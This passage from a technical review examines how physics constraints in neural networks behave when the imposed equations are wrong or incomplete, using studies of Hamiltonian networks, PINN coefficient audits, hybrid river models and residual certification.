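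They also tested simulated walking and hopping robots, whose motors add energy and whose feet hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, and the networks that predicted only acceleration did best. But plain neural ODEs beat both other types on a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor.

Adding physics improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the definition of velocity rather than from conservation of energy. This is encouraging for engineers, because a definition can't have a wrong coefficient and holds with or without friction. The result also agrees with the river forecasts, where conserving water hardly changed accuracy once the networks had plenty of data.

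Later work has not overturned this result. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a Hamiltonian network kept a pendulum's energy nearly constant, while a baseline network had energy errors in the hundreds. For scale, swinging that pendulum from the bottom to the top takes 12 units. Because the comparison is with a plain baseline, it doesn't show which part of the Hamiltonian design helped. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) notes that Hamiltonian structure doesn't guarantee an accurate energy. It builds the energy from smaller functions for each interaction between parts of the system, which gave more accurate long rollouts than other networks with the same structural guarantee.

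### From fewer violations to fewer crashes

None of these studies measures whether the constraints prevent harm once a controller acts on the predictions. A violation rate doesn't show what effect an impossible prediction has. It could make a self-driving car brake for a vehicle that could never have swerved into its lane. It could also make the car drive on, because the model predicts that someone will turn out of the way more sharply than they can. Or it could change nothing, as with the trembling parked car.

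The usual tests can't either, because they are open-loop: they compare predictions with a recording, and nothing acts on the predictions. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for this. In a closed-loop test, the car uses its predictions to drive, and its driving affects the situations it faces next.

Bouzidi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests by connecting several prediction networks to two planners in a simulator based on recorded drives. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving. In some cases, a network with up to 86 per cent fewer weights drove as well as the full version or better. Driving also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which open-loop scores don't measure. These results make the loss of a few centimetres of accuracy a weaker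 objection to a kinematic layer, but they don't show that the layer makes driving safer, because the team didn't test the same network with and without kinematic limits. They compared networks of different sizes and designs. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the simulated car.

Even open-loop scores designed around safety only roughly predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems across two benchmarks. The open-loop collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success, compared with 0.83 for a route-progress score. Both figures are uncertain because the comparison covers only eight systems.

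The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *PlanRL* (2026), which describes a simulated car that checks whether it can physically follow each path it plans. Removing the check lowered the success rate and the driving score on all three benchmarks. This supports applying kinematic limits to the car's own plans, where its engineers know the vehicle. Predictions about other people's vehicles still need a test that runs one network with and without its kinematic layer, using the same planner and traffic that reacts, and counts collisions and needless braking. Abouelazm and colleagues list integration with a planner as future work.

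## What happens when the imposed equation is wrong or incomplete?

Kinematic layers and energy-conserving networks prevent violations of the laws built into them, which helps only if those laws describe the system. Suppose an engineer forgets friction and imposes x'' + x = 0 as a hard constraint on the mass on a spring. At t = 20, the predicted motion still has all its starting energy, while the real mass has about 14 per cent. Better recordings or longer training would not correct this, because the error comes from the imposed equation.

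An equation with a wrong coefficient, a missing term or a wrong form is misspecified. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) lists simplified models, missing effects, drifting parameters and incomplete material relations as causes. Some misspecification is normal. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) points out that physicists derive most of their equations for ideal conditions, so the equations may not hold exactly in practice.

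### A structure with no room for friction

Hamiltonian networks can't represent friction, which Greydanus and colleagues called a fundamental limitation. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Learning Explicit Time-Dependent Dynamical Systems* shows the effect on a simulated spring with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The Hamiltonian network failed to learn the motion from 20 recordings, while a plain network with no built-in physics learned it well. So did a port-Hamiltonian network, which has a separate friction term.

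A Hamiltonian network that also received the time as an input struggled too, and a short calculation shows why. For the oscillator with friction 0.1, Hamilton's equations require

∂H/∂p = p  and  ∂H/∂q = q + 0.1p

Differentiating the first with respect to q gives 0, and differentiating the second with respect to p gives 0.1. For any smooth function H these two results must be equal, so no H, even one that changes with time, can produce this motion.

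Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, got round this by redefining the momentum. For the oscillator, they used p = e^(0.1t)v, where v is the velocity. A suitable H then exists, and their Hamiltonian network could predict a damped oscillator. But converting a measured velocity into this momentum requires the friction coefficient, so the engineer must already know the missing physics. Their Lagrangian network avoids this because it takes the ordinary velocity and the time as inputs.

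Imposing less physics can also work. Gruver and colleagues tested two networks on pendulums with drag. One was a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term. The other was a plain network whose only imposed physics was that velocity is the rate of change of position, and it did nearly as well.

### How far a penalty pulls the estimate

With a soft constraint, data can partly correct a wrong equation. Suppose an engineer has n measurements of the friction coefficient c, with average c̄ and variance σ² each, and adds a penalty of weight λ for departing from an assumed value c₀. Training then minimises

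n(c − c̄)²/σ² + λ(c − c₀)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

ĉ = (n·c̄/σ² + λ·c₀) / (n/σ² + λ)

which is a weighted average of the measurements and the assumption. Take a true friction of 0.10, an assumed friction of 0.05, σ = 0.02 and λ = 25,000. With ten measurements, n/σ² is also 25,000, so the estimate is on average halfway between the two values, at 0.075. With a hundred measurements it averages about 0.095. A hard constraint gives 0.05 whatever the data.

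With ten measurements, the penalty halves the random scatter of the estimate, from 0.0063 to 0.0032, but it also shifts the estimate by 0.025, which increases the total error. The penalty would reduce the total error only if the assumed friction were within about 0.011 of the true value.

A smaller λ would do less harm. The best value is 1/(c − c₀)², where c is the true friction. In this example the best λ is 400, but even then the penalty reduces the total error by less than 1 per cent because the equation is so wrong. And the engineer can't calculate the best λ without knowing how wrong the equation is.

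The estimate improved with more data because the measurement term was a sum, which grows with n. The usual PINN loss instead multiplies the average over the measurements by a fixed weight, so weights that give 0.075 for ten measurements would still give 0.075 for a million. More data would reduce the scatter around the wrong answer but not the bias.

### Bias and variance in a whole network

Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, derive the equivalent trade-off for a network with many weights. Their approximation for the expected squared prediction error is

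κ(1 + d(λ)/N) + βᵀQβ, with β = −λ(Q + λH)⁺b

Here κ is the variance of the measurement noise, N is the number of measurements, and d(λ) is roughly the number of ways the network can still adjust to fit noise. The vector β is the bias in the network's weights. The matrices Q and H describe how sensitive the predictions and the physics residual are to each weight, b describes the pull of the wrong equation, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse.

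Raising λ reduces d(λ) and therefore the error from noise. The bias term grows in proportion to λ² while λ is small, then levels off at a value that depends on how wrong the equation is. So strict enforcement is justified when the noise is large and the equation is nearly right. N appears only in the noise term because Otchere and Shields also average over the measurements. They acknowledge that b is usually unknown and suggest choosing λ by testing on held-out data.

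When the imposed equation is wrong, an engineer can avoid a permanent bias by reducing the weight on the physics penalty as data accumulate. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, prove this for linear equations. Their bound on the squared error includes a term equal to this weight times the squared amount by which the true function violates the equation. The term goes to zero if the weight shrinks at the right pace.

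In the simplest case, the equation states that a quantity is constant. The squared error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of measurements, if the equation is true, but only roughly as n^(−2/3) if it is false, which is the best rate available without the equation. Cutting the squared error to a tenth when the equation is false therefore takes about 32 times as much data, instead of ten times. In a simulation with between 10 and 10,000 measurements, the error fell as n^(−1.02) when the true function was constant and as n^(−0.77) when it was 1 + 0.1|x|.

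This is reassuring, since the wrong equation only removed the speed-up that a correct one would have given. But the result describes what happens as n grows, and many engineers have a small, fixed data set. It also requires a physics weight that shrinks, which a standard PINN doesn't have. More recent theory hasn't taken the question further. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier et al., 2026) calculates how many collocation points a model needs to get the full benefit of an equation, but assumes that the equation is correct.

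### Wrong coefficients that the loss doesn't reveal

When a PINN is trained without measurements, nothing in its loss conflicts with a wrong coefficient. McShannon and Dietrich (2026) studied this in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* using several equations, including those for fluid flow in a square box driven by a sliding lid. For this flow at a Reynolds number of 400, they trained networks with coefficients that were wrong by 5 to 100 per cent. The average difference from the correctly specified solutions ranged from 26 to 71 per cent. But the training losses were between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation, so the loss did not reveal the error.

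The wrong coefficient probably didn't cause all of that difference. A 5 per cent error in the coefficient changed the solution by 32 per cent, while a 10 per cent error changed it by 26 per cent, so much of the change in these mild cases must come from variation between training runs. The results on Burgers' equation are easier to interpret because its exact solution is available. Coefficient errors of 5 to 200 per cent changed the exact solution by 0.25 to 7.3 per cent and the PINN's solution by 0.6 to 8.0 per cent, so the networks solved the altered equations about as accurately as they would have solved the correct one.

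A wrong coefficient can even lower the loss. After 25,000 training steps, box-flow networks trained with a Reynolds number of 600 instead of the correct 400 had an average loss of 0.0063, compared with 0.0075 for the correct networks. A higher Reynolds number means a lower viscosity, which shrinks one of the terms in the residual, so losses for different coefficients aren't comparable. After a second stage of training, the misspecified networks had the higher average loss, 0.00058 compared with 0.00025. But an engineer who has only a misspecified network can't make this comparison.

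### Auditing the coefficient

McShannon and Dietrich propose a check that needs only the finished network. It works when the residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient. A lists the values, at many test points, of the terms without the coefficient, and B lists the values of the terms that it multiplies. The sum of (Aᵢ − νBᵢ)² over the test points is smallest where its derivative, −2ΣBᵢ(Aᵢ − νBᵢ), is zero. This gives

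ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB

For the oscillator, A is x̂'' + x̂ and B is −x̂'. If someone typed a friction of 0.05 into the training code instead of 0.10, a well-trained network satisfies x̂'' + x̂ = −0.05x̂'. A is then 0.05 times B at every point, so the audit returns 0.05. An engineer whose records list 0.10 can see that something went wrong.

A trained network never satisfies its equation exactly, so the estimate needs a margin of error. McShannon and Dietrich divide the test points into 64 tiles, recalculate ν̂ on 400 random resamples of the tiles, and flag the network if ν̂ differs from the recorded value by more than 2.576 times the spread. These are the numbers of networks they flagged on Burgers' equation:

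| Error in the coefficient | After the first stage of training | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 1% too high or too low | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2% too high or too low | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3% too high or too low | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 (too low only) |

These are good detection rates for a check that costs about as much as one evaluation of the loss. McShannon and Dietrich warn that they apply only to Burgers' equation and that other systems need their own calibration. In the box flow, the lid's speed jumps to zero at the corners, which no smooth network can reproduce, and the audit's estimate was off by 11.9 per cent. Smoothing the lid's speed near the corners reduced this to 0.085 per cent. The normalised residual,

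ρ = |A − ν̂B|² / |A|²

gives some warning of such cases. The audit was generally less accurate for networks with a high ρ.

The audit can fail when a coefficient in the equation also shapes the network. McShannon and Dietrich tested this on the one-dimensional fluid model in which Wang, Bennani and colleagues had searched for singularities. The rate at which the solution shrinks appears in the equation and also sets the network's coordinates and how its output decays at large distances. When only the equation had the wrong rate, the audit detected about 45 per cent of the error. The normalised residual was more sensitive, and comparing it with the residual of correct networks revealed an error as small as 0.2 per cent.

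When the equation and the architecture shared the wrong rate, the audit returned that rate almost exactly. The normalised residual stayed in its usual range for errors of up to 2 per cent, so an engineer who believed the wrong rate would have seen nothing unusual. Retraining at many candidate rates might expose the error, since smooth solutions exist only at isolated rates, but this would probably need much more precise training than McShannon and Dietrich used.

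The audit recovers the coefficient that the network encodes, which may differ from the true one. It can catch a typing error, a confusion of units or an outdated setting. But if an engineer measures the friction as 0.05 when it is really 0.10, and trains the network with 0.05, the audit returns 0.05 and the network passes. Only measurements of the real system can reveal that mistake. The audit also doesn't show that the solution is accurate, since some correctly specified box-flow networks had errors of more than 60 per cent against a standard benchmark.

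### When the data and the equation disagree

Measurements reveal a conflict with the equation, but they can be wrong too. Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, kept the equation exact and varied the quality of the data. They used a steady version of Burgers' equation with an added source term, chosen so that they knew the exact solution. Each PINN received the equation, the correct value at one edge and four data points from a conventional solver. The solver's grid was coarse, medium or fine, and a coarser grid gave less accurate data. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors against the exact solution:

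| Source of the four data points | Error of the solver | Error of the PINN |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid (81 points) | 0.28 | 0.097 |
| Medium grid (641 points) | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Fine grid (7,121 points) | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
| Exact solution | – | 0.0000066 |

With coarse data, the correct equation removed about two-thirds of the error, which is more than the marginal improvement Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues describe. But the PINN was still thousands of times less accurate than with fine data. They call this limit a consistency barrier and describe it as an intrinsic lower bound on the error. "Intrinsic" is probably too strong, because the limit should also depend on the weights in the loss. In the friction example, if the assumed value were correct and the measurements were biased, the error would shrink as λ increased.

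The same experiment suggests a practical test. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues retrained the network with many different weights on the physics term and recorded both losses. With fine data, both losses could be low in the same network. With coarse data, lowering one loss raised the other, and the data loss never went much below 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻¹¹ for the fine data. An engineer who sees such a conflict knows that the equation and the data disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The same problem arose when river models had to conserve water even though the rain gauges had missed some of it.

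### Coefficients that absorb a missing term

Engineers often let training adjust a coefficient whose value is uncertain. This works if the form of the equation is right. If a term is missing, the coefficient changes to make up for it, as it did in Yin and colleagues' frictionless pendulum equation.

*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) simulated blood pressure using a model with two resistances to flow, then fitted a model with only one. The larger the missing resistance, the more biased the estimate of the remaining one. The fit also overestimated the measurement noise because it treated the model's error as noise. Adding a term for the discrepancy gave reasonable uncertainty ranges that covered the true values, although learned corrections have their own problems.

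A fit that ignores the missing term can also look far too certain. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), a study of models of the electrical activity of heart cells, found that an imperfect model led to spuriously precise coefficients and confident but wrong predictions. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that the equation is right and measure only the effect of noise, so more data narrow the range around the wrong value. The study also tested several methods that allow for model error. These represented the uncertainty better, but in some parts of the tests every method still gave too narrow a range of outcomes, and in some cases ignoring model error gave the best predictions. The study concludes that safety-critical uses need better methods.

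### Where no data correct the prior

A missing term may have little effect in the conditions where engineers collect data and a large effect elsewhere. Suppose the true friction force on the oscillator is 0.1v + 0.02v³, but the model includes only a force proportional to v. On swings that reach a speed of 0.5, the best-fitting coefficient is 0.104, and the model predicts the motion well. On swings that reach a speed of 3, the best coefficient would be 0.235, so the model fitted to the slow swings has less than half the friction required. Tests on the slow swings would not have shown this error.

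A soft constraint makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose friction depends on temperature, and the engineer has a hundred measurements at 20 °C and none at −10 °C. If the network can learn a separate value for each temperature, the earlier formula applies to each one. At 20 °C the estimate is about 0.095, close to the true 0.10. At −10 °C n is zero, and the formula gives the assumed 0.05 for any λ above zero. A penalty too weak to visibly affect the fit to the training data can determine the whole prediction for conditions unlike those in the data. Real networks share weights between conditions, so measurements at one temperature have some influence on predictions at another, but nothing ensures that this influence is correct.

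The result of Otchere and Shields implies the same for a whole network. For a single weight, their bias is −λb/(Q + λH). If the data contain no information about that weight, Q is zero and the bias is −b/H, however small λ is. Their formula for the prediction error multiplies this bias by Q, so the bias adds nothing to the calculated error. This is correct for new cases that resemble the training data, but the formula misses the error in other cases. Choosing λ on held-out data also misses this error if the held-out data come from the same conditions as the training data.

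Fitting the coefficients more cleverly doesn't correct a wrong or incomplete equation. According to *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), all the popular methods for calibrating imperfect models can interpolate between observations, but none extrapolates well.

An imperfect equation may still be better than none in new conditions. Bauersfeld and colleagues found this with propeller theory when their network had trained only on slow flights. But Li and Zhao's rainfall models showed that more built-in physics doesn't always help a model transfer. An engineer therefore can't assume that physics makes extrapolation safe, and needs at least a few measurements from the conditions that matter most, such as an icy road or a fast descent. In the friction example, ten measurements at −10 °C would move the estimate from 0.05 to 0.075. The average of the measurements alone would be close to 0.10,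 so the engineer could see that the assumed value was wrong.

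## Does a learned correction repair the physics or override it?

An engineer who suspects that an equation is incomplete can keep it and train a network to learn what is missing. Ideally the network learns only the missing part, such as friction, and the equation supplies the rest of the prediction. But a flexible network can also learn to make the whole prediction itself, leaving the equation with almost no influence. Many splits between equation and correction give the same predictions, so accuracy on data similar to the training data doesn't show which has happened.

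### Adding a correction to a wrong equation

The best evidence for repair comes from *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, which uses two networks. A solution network takes an input v, such as a starting state or a load, and predicts the solution û. A correction network takes both v and û and outputs a term C that makes up for the error in the equation. Training minimises

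|N₀[û] + C(û, v)|² + λ|û − u|²

where N₀[û] is the physics residual of the imposed equation and u stands for the measurements. For a spring equation that omits friction, N₀[û] is x̂'' + x̂, and C should learn 0.1x̂'.

The researchers tried this on four simulated problems, using three different wrong equations for Burgers' equation. These are the average relative errors in the solution (for the fluid, in its horizontal velocity):

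| Problem and error in the equation | Correct equation | Wrong equation | Data only | Wrong equation + correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting chemical, reaction term simplified | 0.09% | 161% | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Burgers, false cubic term added | 0.79% | 14.2% | 2.07% | 0.99% |
| Burgers, steepening term missing | 0.79% | 8.0% | 2.07% | 1.01% |
| Burgers, viscosity missing | 0.79% | 6.6% | 2.07% | 0.95% |
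| Fluid in a box, viscosity wrongly held constant | 0.66% | 22.1% | 1.77% | 0.82% |
| Compressed rubbery beam, treated as linear | 0.05% | 1.15% | 0.42% | 0.21% |

The correction reduced the wrong equation's error by a factor of 6 to 870. The largest factor overstates the benefit, because the uncorrected error was 161 per cent, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The network trained only on data is a better baseline, and the corrected model had roughly half its error in every row.

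Learning the correction took a lot of data. For the reacting chemical, the researchers used 1,000 solved cases with 100 measurements of the solution in each. For the fluid, they used 1,000 simulated flows, each with 250 velocity readings inside the box and 6,561 pressure readings. For the beam, they used 200 cases with 200 readings each. When they tried the chemical problem with only five measurements per case, the average of ten networks still followed the true curve in the example they plotted, but with more uncertainty.

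The test cases came from the same ranges as the training cases, such as Reynolds numbers from 100 to 200 for the fluid. The results therefore don't show whether the correction works outside those ranges, where a wrong equation does the most damage.

They also don't show how much the equation contributed. The physics term in the loss is zero if C equals −N₀[û], whatever û the solution network predicts. Unlike APHYNITY, the method does not penalize the size of the correction. The equation can therefore influence the prediction only to the extent that the correction network fails to cancel it.

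Two results on Burgers' equation support this concern. The solutions were accurate to about 1 per cent, but the learned corrections differed from the true missing terms by 19 to 25 per cent. Three very different wrong equations also led to almost the same accuracy. The correction may have repaired all three equally well, or it may hardly have mattered which equation the researchers imposed. Repeating the experiment with a meaningless equation would help settle this, but they didn't try one.

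*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) reports success outside the training range. Its models, which combine known nerve-cell equations with learned electrical currents, handled new kinds of stimulus and predicted well beyond the time window used in training. The paper attributes this to the known equations guiding the network. It also reports that the method still worked when the known part was misspecified. This makes the method more useful in practice, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the known part contributed.

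### A river model that runs backwards

Hydrologists have tried the experiment with meaningless physics. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) used an LSTM to set new coefficients for a hand-written river model each day. The LSTM's inputs were the weather and 22 fixed facts about each basin, such as its soil and slope. It could affect the predicted flow only through the coefficients.

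They used CAMELS-GB, a collection of records from 671 river basins in Great Britain. They trained on October 1980 to December 1997, used the five years before that for validation, and tested on 1998 to 2008. The LSTM steered one of three physical models:

- The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM) is a conventional design with separate stores for snow, soil water, and fast, medium and slow flow. It has eight coefficients.
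- The bucket model has a single store and two coefficients.
- The nonsense model sends rain straight into the slow groundwater store, then through the medium-speed store and up into the soil, and only then into the river.

These are the median NSE scores:

| Physical model | On its own | Steered by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 |

A plain LSTM with no physical model scored 0.87, and none of the hybrids beat it. The nonsense hybrid scored 0.07 below the plain LSTM and 0.04 below the hybrid with sensible physics. Without an LSTM, the sensible and nonsense models were 0.25 apart, so the LSTM in the hybrids removed most of the difference between them. The nonsense hybrid also beat the conventional SHM in 60 per cent of basins, although the team had calibrated SHM separately for each basin.

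The remaining gap may also overstate the value of the sensible physics. Training pushed the coefficients of the nonsense model's first two stores to their lower limits, so that water passed through them sooner. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think wider limits might have raised that model's score further.

Dams and water transfers, which the physical models leave out, don't explain the pattern. On 60 basins with little human influence, the plain LSTM scored 0.88, the SHM hybrid 0.87, the bucket hybrid 0.88 and the nonsense hybrid 0.82.

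The bucket model shows how a network can bypass a physical structure by changing one number. Its outflow is Q = S/k, where S is the stored water and k is a coefficient between 1 and 500. Suppose the bucket holds 50 millimetres and the river carries 2 millimetres a day. Setting k to 25 gives the right flow. If the bucket holds 60 millimetres after a storm and the river carries 12 millimetres a day, setting k to 5 gives the right flow. A network that can predict the flow can nearly always find a k that produces it, so the equation puts almost no constraint on how storage and flow are related.

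The network can't override conservation of mass, because no choice of k releases water that the bucket doesn't hold. This showed in the worst basins, with the SHM hybrid's NSE falling below zero in 44, compared with 3 for the plain LSTM. Thirty-seven of those 44 were also among the worst for SHM alone, which led Acuña Espinoza and colleagues to suspect faulty rain or evaporation records. As in the tests of the mass-conserving LSTM, enforcing the law exactly made predictions worse where the records didn't balance.

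Flow records may also be a poor guide to which structure is right. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compared conventional river models with more flexible networks built from the same mass-conserving units. The two approaches selected the same structure in only 173 of 513 basins, although their overall accuracy differed little.

### Measuring how hard the network works

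With a perfect physical model, the right coefficients would be constants and the network would have nothing to adjust. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a measurement. They used entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how often a quantity takes each value over the test period. For a coefficient spread evenly over a range of width w, H is simply log w. That gives 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01, so a steadier coefficient has a lower entropy.

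Comparing the coefficients directly was unfair, because adding a coefficient that barely varies lowers the total entropy. The team therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal values, of which every model compared had the same number. Entropy lower than a plain LSTM's means that the physical model has made the network's task easier, and higher entropy means that it has made the task harder.

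They first tested this on artificial rivers whose true model they knew, a single store with outflow Q = S^1.2/24. When the LSTM set the coefficients of this model, it kept them almost constant and recovered their true values. When it set k in a store with Q = S/k instead, k kept changing, because the two formulas agree only if k = 24/S^0.2, which is 15.1 when the store holds 10 millimetres and 9.6 when it holds 100.

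In another version, the team gave the LSTM the true model plus an unnecessary threshold. The LSTM repaired the physics by setting the threshold to zero, which restored the true model. But all the versions fitted the flow almost perfectly, so the accuracy scores could not distinguish this repair from the cases in which the LSTM was compensating for a wrong model.

The physical models usually made the task harder on the real British rivers. The median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for the nonsense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the bucket hybrid. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of basins, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in 8 of the 671 basins.

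To find out why the nonsense model needed less correction from the LSTM than the sensible one, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one basin, number 73014. There the LSTM held the level of the groundwater store almost constant, so water passed through instead of collecting. It also made the capacity of the soil store follow its contents, so any new water overflowed at once. As a result, the three stores in the wrong order acted as one store with a short delay.

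In the same basin, the LSTM treated the sensible model similarly, leaving its slow groundwater store unused. The predicted flow did not show this, because it closely resembled the flow SHM predicted on its own.

Low entropy therefore doesn't mean that the network has stayed consistent with the physics, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge, because the structure may just have been easy to bypass. Entropy doesn't track accuracy either, since the bucket hybrid had the highest median entropy and the best NSE of the three hybrids. When the team let the LSTM vary only one of SHM's eight coefficients, the entropy rose well above that of the full hybrid, although the network could change the model far less.

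The measure is best read as how much the learned component does. Seeing what that achieves also requires a plot of the coefficients and stores over time. The comparison on real rivers is also less strict than the one on artificial data, because the models were not equally accurate. *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, a conference summary of this work by Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), calls it "risky at best" to claim that such a hybrid is interpretable because of its prescribed structure.

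Supplying the physics as an input didn't avoid the problem. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues ran each physical model with fixed coefficients and gave its flows and storage levels to an LSTM as extra data. Accuracy came close to that of a plain LSTM but didn't exceed it. The nonsense model's output lowered the network's entropy in nearly 80 per cent of basins, more often than the sensible models' output did.

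### Soil moisture for free

A hybrid can still estimate quantities it wasn't trained to predict. The SHM hybrid was trained only on river flow, but one of its stores represents soil water. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the level of that store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, and found a median correlation of 0.86.

This is weak evidence that the physics survived, because the nonsense hybrid reached 0.85 and the bucket hybrid 0.82. Soil moisture mostly follows rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs, so almost any store that fills and drains will rise and fall at about the right times. Correlation also ignores the amount of water, so a store that always held five times too much would still have a correlation of 1.

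The sensible model's soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with that of SHM run alone, which is a better sign because it suggests the LSTM had not changed the store's timing much. But SHM alone also reached a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, so the LSTM did not improve that agreement.

A plain LSTM can also provide soil moisture estimates. Earlier researchers trained a small extra model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from the LSTM's internal values, and reached a correlation of 0.90. The probe needs some soil moisture data for training, whereas the hybrid needs none. That is an advantage for quantities that nobody has measured, but without measurements nobody can check whether the hybrid's store still represents the quantity it is named after.

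### Floods beyond the training data

Physical structure should help most in conditions the network has never seen. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the American flood test of Frame and colleagues on 531 basins and added a hybrid model. The test keeps the largest floods out of training. In the hybrid, an LSTM controlled 16 parallel copies of HBV, a standard river model.

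Over the whole test period, the plain LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV alone 0.64. The LSTM was also slightly better on floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the differences in error between the LSTM and the hybrid were smaller than those between training runs with different random starts. On floods with return periods above 50 years, typical errors were close to 60 per cent, too large for any of these models to be used for flood warnings.

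The hybrid did predict higher flood peaks than a plain LSTM, which was its one clear advantage. The plain LSTM computes the flow as a weighted sum of internal values that always lie between −1 and 1, which limits its output. Here the limit was 83.9 millimetres a day, so however much rain fell, the network could not predict the few real floods that exceeded 200. The hybrid's stores have no such limit.

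The hybrid still underestimated the largest floods. In some, the recorded rain was less than the water that reached the river, and a hybrid that conserves mass can't supply the difference unless it has enough melting snow. In others there was enough rain, but HBV has no fast route to the river, so its stores spread the peak over too long a time. The LSTM adjusted a coefficient to compensate, but the coefficient reached the limit of its allowed range.

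Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence that either the LSTM or the hybrid extrapolates better. They point out that leaving large floods out of training lowered the maximum flow the LSTM could predict, so the problem would be smaller in normal use. They also didn't test a hybrid with deliberately wrong physics. Any model made of water stores lacks such a maximum, even if the stores are in the wrong order, so the hybrid's higher peaks don't show that HBV's physics was right.

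### Swapping in a wrong model

The test with the nonsense model can be repeated on any hybrid by replacing the physical model with one that is clearly wrong, retraining with the same network and data, and measuring how much performance drops. If it hardly drops, the physics was not responsible for the accuracy. On the British rivers, replacing SHM with the nonsense model lowered NSE by 0.04, and replacing it with a single bucket raised NSE by 0.02.

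Other papers recommend similar controls. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) advises anyone who builds an assumed structure into a PINN to train it again with the physics removed. In its example, a network whose training included neither the physics nor the source driving the flow still had a residual 11 times lower than the PINN with the assumed structure. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) removes one piece of structure at a time and also tests a plain network of equal size. This helps show which piece is responsible for a result, and repeating each run from different random starts shows whether a small drop is more than random variation.

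The original physics may be right even if swapping it out makes no difference. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves a related result about rules such as "fire severity never falls as temperature rises". A model that ignores temperature satisfies both this rule and its opposite, so the best model under either rule is at least as accurate as the best model without temperature. If other inputs carry the same information, ignoring temperature barely reduces accuracy, and both the right rule and the wrong one look harmless.

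Kriuk demonstrated this on 26,681 wildfire records. A model given only the location achieved 92.9 per cent of the full model's score. Imposing the same rules on four weather inputs lowered the score by 0.047 when the model was also given the location, and by 0.347 when it wasn't.

The river hybrids were in a similar position. The swap shows that their LSTM didn't need SHM to predict flow, since it already had the weather, the facts about each basin and 17 years of records from hundreds of rivers. The same test would be more informative with a short record, or on floods larger than any in training. It should also measure what the physics is meant to improve, such as soil moisture, where replacing SHM with nonsense caused a drop of only 0.01.

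Bauersfeld and colleagues' hybrid model of a racing quadrotor did better on a milder version of this test, which replaced its propeller theory with the simple thrust law, a crude but not absurd approximation. The change raised the hybrid's force error by about a third after training at all speeds and by about half after training on slow flights only, so the better physics was contributing to the model's accuracy.

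## Can physical plausibility be guaranteed before deployment?

Swapping in a wrong physical model shows whether the original physics improved the predictions in a test, but the result applies only to the inputs tested. To guarantee anything about new inputs, engineers need a certificate, which is a proven limit on the worst case over a whole region of inputs.

Even for a small PINN, the typical residual at the training points can be well below the limit certified for the whole interval. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a PINN trained at 50 collocation points between 0 and 1, with a root-mean-square residual of about 0.019 at those points. Dividing the interval into 10,000 pieces and bounding the residual on each one gave a certified limit of 0.077, about four times as large. The residual rose steeply near both ends of the interval. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed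 Neural Networks* (2026) likewise states that the values of the loss terms in training do not certify the predicted solution.

### Bounding the residual everywhere

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, developed a method called ∂-CROWN that certifies a PINN after training. In its simplest form, it looks for three limits:

|û(0, z) − u₀(z)|² ≤ δₛ at every place z

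|û(t, z) − g(t, z)|² ≤ δₑ at every time and place on the edges

|r(t, z)|² ≤ δₚ at every time and place

Here u₀ is the known starting state, g the known value at the edges and r the physics residual.

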